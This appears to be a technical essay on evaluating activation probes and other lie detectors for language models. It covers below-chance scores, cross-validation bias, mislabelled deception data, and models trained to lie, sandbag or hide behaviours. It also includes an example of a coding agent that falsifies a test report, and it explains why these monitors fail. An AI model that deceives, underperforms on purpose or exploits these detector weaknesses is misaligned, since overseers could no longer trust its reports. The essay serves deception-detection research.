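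Comparing results with and without the correction can still be informative. Some neuroscientists have argued that classifiers appear to detect which task a person is doing when they really detect how long the person takes to respond, though others found no such effect. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* therefore repeated its analysis with reaction times regressed out, to see whether accuracy fell. It also tested the auditory cortex, which had no role in the task and should have given chance accuracy. In a probe study, a large drop would mean the score depended on the confound or on a signal that the data cannot separate from it. If the score hardly changes, the researcher should also train a flexible classifier to predict the confound from the cleaned activations, to check that the regression removed it.

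## What a score below chance means

Several probes in the persona and compliance tests scored far below 0.5. A probe that scores 0.17 ranks honest answers above deceptive ones 83% of the time, so a low score doesn't mean that the probe has no information. Scores below chance have three main causes: bad luck with a small sample, a bias in cross-validation, and a real signal whose relation to the label has reversed.

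Luck is the easiest explanation to check. With 500 answers per class, only one in twenty uninformative probes scores below 0.47, so luck can't explain a score of 0.17.

### How cross-validation lowers scores

Suppose a researcher has ten honest and ten deceptive answers and tests each one on a classifier trained on the other 19. If the activations contain nothing useful, the classifier predicts whichever class is more common in its training data. When the test answer is deceptive, ten honest and nine deceptive answers remain, so the classifier predicts "honest". When the test answer is honest, it predicts "deceptive", so it is wrong all 20 times and its accuracy is 0%. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) credits this observation to a 1995 paper by Kohavi.

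Real classifiers make a milder version of the same mistake, because their predictions drift towards the average label in the training data. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran leave-one-out on random data and calculated the AUROC from the pooled predictions. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and random forests averaged 0.48. A logistic regression that scored 0.5 in this set-up would be about two standard deviations above the average for random data, so treating 0.5 as chance could hide a real signal.

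Researchers can prevent this by keeping the class balance the same in every training set. If the classes are the same size, they can do this by holding out one honest and one deceptive answer together. Austin and colleagues instead remove one random training example from the class opposite to the test example. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

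Holding out whole scenarios can make the imbalance larger. If three of six scenarios always lead to deception and the other three never do, holding out a deceptive scenario leaves three honest scenarios and two deceptive ones in the training set. Generating more answers per scenario doesn't reduce this imbalance.

Balancing a confound across the whole dataset can also push a probe's score below chance. Suppose each of four scenarios has one honest and one deceptive answer, and the deceptive answer is the longer one in exactly two of them. A probe that detects only length should score 50%. But suppose the researcher holds out each scenario in turn and trains on the other three. When the deceptive answer is longer in the held-out scenario, it is shorter in two of the three training scenarios, so the probe learns that short answers are deceptive and gets both test answers wrong. When the held-out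 deceptive answer is shorter, the probe learns the opposite rule and again gets both wrong, so its accuracy across all four rounds is 0%.

Görgen and colleagues demonstrated this with the order of two conditions in a brain-scanning experiment. An ordinary t-test doesn't detect the confound, because the confound's average is the same in both classes. They recommend running the same cross-validation on the confound, which here means giving the classifier the answer lengths instead of the activations. An accuracy of 0% would reveal the problem. Holding out two scenarios at a time, one of each type, brings the accuracy back to 50%.

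### A lopsided null distribution

Scores can fall below chance even when every training set is balanced. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, studied linear classifiers on small samples with weak signals. The distribution of cross-validated accuracies was asymmetric, with the most common values above chance and some far below it.

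Etzel (2016), in a blog post also titled *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, explains the low scores. If the held-out examples of a class average above the class mean, the remaining examples must average below it. When two classes have nearly the same mean, removing the test set can therefore reverse the order of their means in the training data. In one round of Etzel's simulation with 12 examples per class, the classifier got only one of eight test examples right.

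Suppose a feature is either present or absent in each answer and is unrelated to deception. A researcher holds out each of the 100 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer in turn. The classifier learns which class has the feature more often and guesses when there is a tie.

| Deceptive answers with the feature | Honest answers with the feature | Cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
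| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 25% |
| 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 40% |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% |

Accuracy is lowest when the classes are most alike. It still averages 50% over all random datasets, because each classifier is independent of its test examples. About half of these datasets give 60% or more, and the rest give 45% or less.

A null distribution can therefore be centred on 50% without being symmetric, and tests that assume a normal distribution may give the wrong p-value. Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend reporting p-values from randomisation tests, and argue that accuracy is a poor measure of effect strength. Etzel agrees with the advice but finds some of their null distributions oddly shaped, and suspects that the way they shuffled the labels is the cause. Etzel thinks an accuracy far below chance usually means that the signal is weak or that there is an error, such as mislabelled data.

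### Signals that reverse between datasets

Neither explanation accounts for a below-chance score in a large test on a separate dataset. In 2026, one researcher fitted probes to five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets from the Apollo study: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The researcher trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two.

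| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the same dataset | 0.88–0.91 (averages for the five models) |
| All 30 transfers to another dataset | 0.468 (mean) |
| Role-play to sandbagging, five models | 0.157–0.273 |

The mean of 0.468 is close to chance, but it combines two different results. The five transfers from role-play to sandbagging average 0.21, and the other 25 average about 0.52. With 420 deceptive and 512 honest sandbagging examples, a useless probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.019, so even the highest of the five scores, 0.273, is 12 standard deviations below chance.

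The test is weak evidence of what the small models intended, because a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the responses. In the sandbagging data, the collection a question came from is also enough by itself to predict the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Any property that goes with deception in the role-play data and honesty in the sandbagging data could reverse a probe's ranking.

Formatting was one possible explanation, since the role-play responses are free conversation and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. In a follow-up, the same researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer. The main test used Llama 3.2 3B and 912 examples, with a separate probe for each way of averaging activations.

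| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence raised the score by 0.207 with one averaging rule and lowered it by 0.192 with the other. The 95% interval for the difference between these changes was 0.350 to 0.448. Removing only the formatting tags had hardly helped in earlier tests, so the tags alone probably don't explain the reversal, but other aspects of formatting might. The fixed sentence also deleted the reasoning that had shown the model was sandbagging, so its effect could come from the change in style or the change in content. Averaging the last four tokens was enough to remove the reversal on the original responses.

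The choice of layer can also determine whether a probe scores above or below chance. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also transferred a probe from role-play to sandbagging on Llama 3.1 8B, and got an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the five-model test. They read a layer about halfway through the network instead of about a quarter of the way, though other settings differed as well. Al Zami and colleagues changed only the layer. On the data where Llama 3.3 70B falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, their supervised probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. A score below chance therefore shows how a particular probe behaves on particular data, not necessarily how the model represents deception.

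Sometimes the reversal comes from how a dataset defines a lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. They labelled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as we would expect if it had partly learned to recognise factual truth. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each of them, so the poor transfer doesn't show that the activations lacked a shared signal.

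### Truth and the prescribed answer

A truth probe can score below chance on a model trained to deceive even if the model has neither hidden the truth nor stopped representing it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report that value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

| Listener | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
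|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect the secret value using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the labels for the secret value and the prescribed answer are identical, so the researcher can't tell from the training data which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu, who designed the game, calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the secret value and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. If it scores 0.01 on the secret value, it scores 0.99 on the prescribed answer. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer will therefore score below chance on the secret value, whether or not the model still represents that value.

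If the model replied "0" or "1", a probe could also succeed by detecting the symbol the model was about to write. Jayabahu therefore gave each question its own random code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The table compares probes trained on allies alone with probes trained on both allies and rivals. All scores measure how well the probes detect the secret value at the final layer in held-out conversations with rivals.

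| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded for deceiving | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The secret value was still detectable in all four models. Separating the two labels may not have caused the whole improvement, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Aliasing can cause a reversal but doesn't always, and the ally-trained probe for Mistral did not reverse. Mistral had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time by chance.

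Retraining a probe for each condition can make the model appear to have changed. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and trained a new probe for each on the conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, these probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with another wording and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals, although both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies.

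Jayabahu's attempts to predict when a probe would reverse mostly failed. The rate of deception didn't predict reversals, since an instructed Mistral model deceived every rival and its probe still scored 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it was not playing the game properly. The model's confidence in its answers didn't predict reversals either. On Llama, probes reversed after reward training but not after an instruction to deceive, which suggested that training hides the truth in a way that instructions don't. This difference disappeared in eight comparisons on other models, where the trained and instructed versions both always told allies the truth and always deceived rivals, and every probe scored 0.000.

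The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than the model's beliefs. When instructed models had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both listeners could still find it in Gemma's later layers, but no model in this version deceived reliably. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains other published failures. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may not have.

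### When to test in both directions

A two-sided test, which counts surprisingly low scores as well as surprisingly high ones, is the right choice for testing whether a probe's scores have any relation to the labels in a new dataset. Because the null distribution may be lopsided, the researcher should calculate a p-value for each direction and double the smaller one. If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as low as the real labels, the p-value is 2 × (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.01. Choosing the direction of a one-sided test to match the observed score would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 10%.

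A one-sided test is appropriate for testing whether a probe works as a detector, because only a score above chance supports that claim. It is usually appropriate for cross-validation within one dataset too, where a score significantly below chance is a reason to check the splits and labels, not evidence of a reversed signal.

A reversed probe fails as a detector because it tends to flag honest answers instead of deceptive ones. Flipping the sign in the five-model test would have raised the sandbagging AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but finding out that the sign was wrong required labelled sandbagging examples. A few might be enough. With a true AUROC of 0.157, five independent pairs of honest and deceptive answers would reveal the right direction 97% of the time. But the flipped probe would fail on role-play, where the Llama 3.1 8B probe's AUROC would drop from 0.94 to 0.06. Anyone using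 the probe would have to know which kind of deception they were looking for before they could interpret its score.

A probe whose scores run in the right direction can still have a useless threshold. Al Zami and colleagues set their layer-40 probe to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and at that threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies, despite its AUROC of 0.936.

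## Whether the examples labelled deceptive really are

All the tests so far assume that the labels are correct. If the answers labelled deceptive come from a model playing a villain at the user's request, a significant result may show only an association with role-play. No null distribution can reveal this mistake, because shuffling the labels doesn't change what they mean.

Random labelling errors are less misleading, because they lower the score. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled deceptive are really honest, and a share $b$ of those labelled honest are really deceptive. If the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, a probe with a true AUROC of $A$ will have a measured AUROC of

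$$0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5)$$

Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check some Liars' Bench labels for multiple-choice questions that a model might answer wrongly to avoid helping someone cause harm. The checker disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B and 13% of those on honest answers. If every disagreement were a labelling error, a perfect detector would score only 0.765. The real effect is uncertain because the checker also makes mistakes, and because a model that believes an incorrect answer key is still lying when it contradicts that key.

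### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that a detector of strategic deception works. Their argument has four steps:

1. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest.
2. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so labelling it requires knowing what the model believes and wants.
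3. The examples that researchers have used so far also fit simpler explanations.
4. Good scores on those examples therefore don't show that a detector works on strategic deception.

Most of Smith and colleagues' evidence concerns the third step. Apparent deception may have a simpler explanation, such as a conditioned response. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by changing what its listener knows and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

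A model may also make a false statement because it is role-playing. In one scenario from MASK, a public test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and gaze, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

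A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim when asked to stop role-playing. They infer that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its false claim sincere. The comparison doesn't settle this. Only the second prompt says that the role is a pretence, so a merely obedient model might also treat the two prompts differently.

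Biologists have similar trouble identifying deception in animals, but they can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model also only produces text, so there are no other actions to compare with its words.

Smith and colleagues themselves suggest a possible exception to the first step. Two equally good players could compete at a game that rewards lying, with only one of them given a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful, and showing this doesn't require labelling any lies. But the detector might only have learned which roles in the game tend to involve lying, so it would also need testing on other games.

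### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and conclude that none is sufficient alone.

| Workaround | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take the labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
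| Train a model to hold a belief and lie about it | Training may produce only a reflex |
| Study deception that arises in realistic tasks | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Hope that detectors built on simple cases transfer | Checking the transfer requires the missing examples |

The last one may turn out to be true, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that transfer will fail. But it provides no labels, so nobody can use it to test a detector. Realistic tasks have a clear advantage over conversations because a model's actions can contradict its words. If a coding agent reads a report of failed tests, edits the report and then tells the user that all tests passed, its actions are evidence that it knew the claim was false.

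### The case for a narrower target

If a probe only has to detect statements the model believes are false, the labels depend on the model's beliefs but not its goals. For many simple facts, those beliefs are fairly easy to measure. Researchers can ask the model the same question several times when nothing rewards lying, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. von Klinski and colleagues call this the model's "default belief" and count any statement that contradicts it as a lie. Organisers of a lie-detection contest in July 2026 used a similar rule, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part.

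Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, but their main reservation is that a belief measured in one context may not persist in another, as the Qwen experiment illustrates. Cooney and colleagues therefore count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. Other researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds in any context. This makes labelling easier, but some of the statements labelled as lies may be sincere.

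A lie detector can also miss deception that involves no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Mr Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but hid that he had had one himself. Berger disputes a claim by Smith and colleagues that detecting known falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception.

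To test this, Berger trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then ran them on three kinds of answer to 97 questions. The table shows the share of answers that the probes for Gemma 2 9B flagged.

| Answer | Read alone | Read after the question |
|---|---|---|
| False | 84% | 80% |
| Misleading but not false | 47% | 64% |
| Honest | 18% | 5% |

The 47% isn't really a detection rate. For example, one question is about what hippos eat, and the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Without the question, that answer is an ordinary statement about predators, so flagging it is a false alarm. The second column is better evidence because the probe caught most of the misleading answers there, though it may have been responding to the mismatch between question and answer.

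Smith and colleagues' claim is also easier to defend because they suggest asking follow-up questions and running the detector on the replies. If Bronston had been asked directly whether he had ever held an account in his own name, he would have had to admit that he had, refuse to answer or lie.

### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

Von Klinski and colleagues accept that the conspiracy theorist's claim about the Moon landing isn't a clear case of deception, but they count it as a lie because it may mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making it. Smith and colleagues compare the model to an actor or a novelist, who knowingly says false things without trying to fool anyone. They also point out that if fiction counts as falsehood, even an honest character's lines might have to count as lies.

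One factual question in this dispute is whether the model still represents the claim as false while it plays the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They used false claims that the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and scored them with truth probes on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also challenged the model by saying that many experts disagreed. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

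| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the persona's character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

(The malicious model's claims were different. The shift is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities.)

Prompting alone also changed the model's statements much more than their probe scores. This supports von Klinski and colleagues' assumption that a model playing a role usually still represents the facts. But after the second kind of training, the model defended its claims most often, although the probe's scores had moved only slightly. Whether that model believes the claims depends on whether one measures belief by what the model says or by the probe's scores. It would also be circular to use a truth probe to decide which statements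 are lies and then use those labels to test truth probes.

The rest of the dispute is about the detector's purpose. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from giving false medical advice has good reason to flag role-played falsehoods, but someone testing whether a model is scheming against its developers does not, because a detector could score well on role-play and still miss the scheming.

### Checking what a trained liar believes

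Cooney and colleagues tried to train deceptive models whose beliefs they could verify. They used Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before answering. For each behaviour the model was meant to hide, they wrote a system prompt telling it to reason about the behaviour openly but deny it in its answers. They collected responses under this prompt, had another model make small edits, and trained the Qwen models on the edited responses without the prompt. They did this for seven behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, and ended up with 13 usable models.

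Their main check was to discard any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the training data had included such reasoning, so a model could have learned to recite the belief without holding it. So they also wrote tasks in which the belief matters but the question doesn't mention it. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". Qwen 3.5 models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks, and Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. The sandbagging models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

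This is good evidence of belief in the practical sense that Smith and colleagues use, where a model believes something to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour. However, Cooney and colleagues describe these extra tests only for the six gender and sandbagging models. For the other seven of the 13 models, the evidence of belief comes mainly from the written reasoning.

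Most earlier trained liars had weaker support. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of them:

- For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One team wrote that its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".
- For another three, the developers had kept the secret word, decoded instruction or test triggers out of the training data. The models could still have learned a pattern without representing any secret.
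- The remaining family, which concealed the user's gender, had the best evidence. Even so, an earlier model trained to assume that the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time in the new tests.

Many of these models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Before any such training, it falsely reported having four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

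### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared their two activation probes with two other detectors. One was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer. The other asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its statement and classified the probabilities of its replies. The table gives balanced accuracy. Its first two columns cover the original Qwen models when a prompt told or encouraged them to lie.

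| Detector | Prompted, Qwen 3.5 | Prompted, Qwen 3.6 | Trained liars, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71. The labels may explain part of this trend, since more capable models may respond more distinctly to an instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues treat the prompted test mainly as a way to compare detectors, because some of its prompts may have changed what the models believed. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, though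 they may be useful in an audit alongside other methods.

### When the label and the signal have the same source

The judge's score of 0.82 is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They kept only lies that were evident from the model's reasoning, then tested a judge that reads that reasoning. The same judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on prompted lies by four older models that don't write out their reasoning. The selection may have helped the probes too, because the activations at an answer depend on the reasoning before it, so the probes' failure is more convincing than the judge's success.

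This circularity is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test with verified beliefs can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose.

Instructions can cause the same problem. In one example from Bajwa and Poesio, a salesperson AI assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. The answer is identical in the honest and deceptive versions. The honest system prompt says that the shirt isn't cotton, while the deceptive one says that it is and that the AI badly needs a reward for selling it. A probe can't tell the two versions apart by the wording of the answer, but it could do so by detecting the talk of reward in the prompt. The model also didn't write the answer, so it may never have chosen to tell the lie that the label describes.

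A judge model can also supply the labels. MASK checks whether a response contradicts one chosen fact, and Smith and colleagues found that this misses some lies. In one case, a church's AI assistant admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK labelled the response honest, while a judge that read the whole transcript labelled it a lie. Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge, but they point out that if its verdicts were used as the labels, the judge would score 100% by definition. Any probe that disagreed would be marked wrong, even when the judge was mistaken.

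A detector can score well without detecting a model's beliefs, even when the labels are based on those beliefs. In the July 2026 contest, EleutherAI used a small judge model that answered each question itself and then checked the claims in the reply. This method had a mean AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.565 to 0.644 for the organisers' three activation probes. EleutherAI questions how far this counts as lie detection, since a model could have a belief that its text never reveals.

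Fact-checking works in such tests because the models' beliefs are usually true. Von Klinski and colleagues dropped questions that a model got wrong in its default role, and Cooney and colleagues did the same for their prompted lies, so a false answer nearly always contradicts the model's belief. Questions on which a model is consistently mistaken would show whether a detector tracks the model's beliefs or only checks facts. Suppose a model always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but answers "Canberra" when told to lie. A detector that only checks facts would label that answer honest, while one that tracks the model's beliefs would label it deceptive.

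## Published probes for lying and instructed deception

The first lie detectors to read language models' activations were trained on true and false statements, not on lies. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and fed them to two small open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% on OPT and 83% on Llama 2.

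Luck can't explain these figures. Even if the statements carried only as much information as a tenth as many independent ones, a classifier no better than chance would nearly always score within 4 points of 50%. The choice of layer can't explain them either, because the worst of the five layers Azaria and Mitchell tried still averaged 64% on OPT and 71% on Llama 2.

They also shuffled the labels, but only to see how well the classifier could fit its own training examples. It fitted 86.4% of the original labels and 62.5% of the shuffled ones, so it had not simply memorised the examples. A permutation test would have required measuring its accuracy on the held-out topics after each shuffle.

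The evidence that the activations add information beyond the text is weaker. A classifier that used BERT sentence embeddings was only 54% accurate, so the wording reveals little about whether a statement is true. But a reader who knows the facts can judge a statement from its text. On 245 statements that OPT had written itself, GPT-4 was 84.4% accurate from the text alone. The probe was at most 64% accurate, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell tuned its threshold on some of these statements.

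The 28th layer worked best on OPT's own statements, whereas the 20th had worked best before. Azaria and Mitchell call the 28th layer's lead statistically significant. They compared 14 training runs per layer, but every run used the same 245 statements, so the test rules out chance differences in starting weights but not in the choice of statements. With 245 statements, an accuracy near 63% has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the 28th layer led the next best by less than 2 points.

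Despite the paper's title, the experiment tested whether activations reveal a statement's truth, and it did not involve deception. Nobody had asked OPT to mislead anyone, and its false statements were probably mistakes.

### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt this classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model, and added "not" to some of the test statements. The table shows its accuracy across three layers.

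| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A classifier that ignored the word "not" would get a negated statement right only when it got the original wrong, which is about 18% of the time. The real classifier scored above 18% but below chance. It had evidently learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and often with falsehood in negated ones.

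The last row is hard to interpret, although it looks like the most damaging result. The extra training data included the original version of every negated test statement, as well as negated statements from the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann treat this as extra help, but it could also have lowered accuracy, because a classifier that recognises a fact from its training data tends to mislabel the negation. A fairer test would have kept both versions of each test fact out of the training data.

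They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that needs no labels. It shows the model a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that make this loss small:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises pairs in which both are 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann report that the original probes were often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than asking the models directly. Average accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in the original study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

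On LLaMA, the method achieved a low loss but an accuracy of just 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect the word "not". A pair with scores of 0.97 and 0.03 has a loss of only 0.0009, whichever of the two statements is true. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of plain and negated statements separately, but that didn't work here.

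Even an accuracy of 57% may not be better than chance. Training doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researcher picks the direction that gives the higher accuracy, and no probe can score below 50%. On 100 independent statements, a useless probe would average 54%.

A better way of standardising the activations might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical consistency can never single out truth. For any statement, the probability that it is true and widely believed plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed also equals 1. A probe that detects whether a statement is both true and widely believed would therefore satisfy the loss just as well.

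They doubt that an accurate probe necessarily reads a model's beliefs. Suppose someone predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or act on them.

### From false statements to instructed lies

According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Bürger and colleagues later separated truth from negation by using one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is negated. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions in existing truth probes and propose a probe with more than two classes, so that a statement can be classified as neither true nor false.

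Other researchers replaced the true and false statements in the training data with instructions to be honest or dishonest, hoping to detect the intention to lie. These probes also raised false alarms. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) tested one such design. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the resulting classifiers caught most lies but also flagged much that was not a lie, and were better at separating factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

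### A hundred directions for deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used longer texts. They reduced multiple-choice questions to two options each and asked six models to write a persuasive argument for one option, whether or not it was right. They labelled arguments for wrong options deceptive. Both classes used the same prompt template, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting an instruction to lie.

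A linear probe on the last token was over 90% accurate for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, about 80% for ordinary Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and below 70% for the smaller models. The trend may partly reflect the quality of the examples, because larger models were better at arguing for the option they were given, although the researchers tried to filter out arguments that didn't follow the instructions.

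Boxo and colleagues compared the probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were given the question and the argument, and described the probes as competitive. This is a modest result, because a model that can answer the question correctly can label the arguments without detecting deception. It's also unclear whether the probed models were deceiving anyone, since the prompt openly instructed them to put persuasion before accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this may not be true deception. They didn't test the probes on any other kind of lie.

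They also tried to count the directions that carry the signal. They trained a classifier, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

These counts lack a baseline, because Boxo and colleagues didn't repeat the removal with shuffled labels. What shuffling would give depends on which examples they used to measure accuracy:

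- On held-out examples, shuffled labels should give about 50% in every round, so the count should be close to zero.
- On the training examples, shuffled labels would give at least one direction and possibly many more. Qwen 7B has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, enough for the first classifier to fit almost any labelling of 400 arguments perfectly.

The paper doesn't describe a split into training and test data. But accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, which is hard to explain if the researchers tested flexible classifiers on the same examples they used for training. They probably tested on held-out arguments. If so, shuffled labels would be unlikely to produce dozens of rounds with above-chance accuracy.

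Luck could still add some rounds if every round uses the same test arguments, because a lucky set can keep the accuracy slightly above 50% many times in a row. A permutation test would shuffle the labels, repeat the whole removal procedure, and record how many rounds it takes to reach chance.

Even if a count of a hundred directions passes this test, the model may have fewer separate deception signals. Suppose one activation is the label (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest) plus noise, and a second activation contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. After the researcher removes that direction, the sum of the two activations remains. It equals the label plus twice the noise, so the next classifier also beats chance. The procedure finds two directions, although only one activation depends on the label. Removing the difference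 between the class averages instead would have deleted the signal in one step.

### Choosing the training instructions

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the training instructions mattered more than any other factor on Llama 3.3 70B. They were just as dominant on Gemma 2 9B, where the pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

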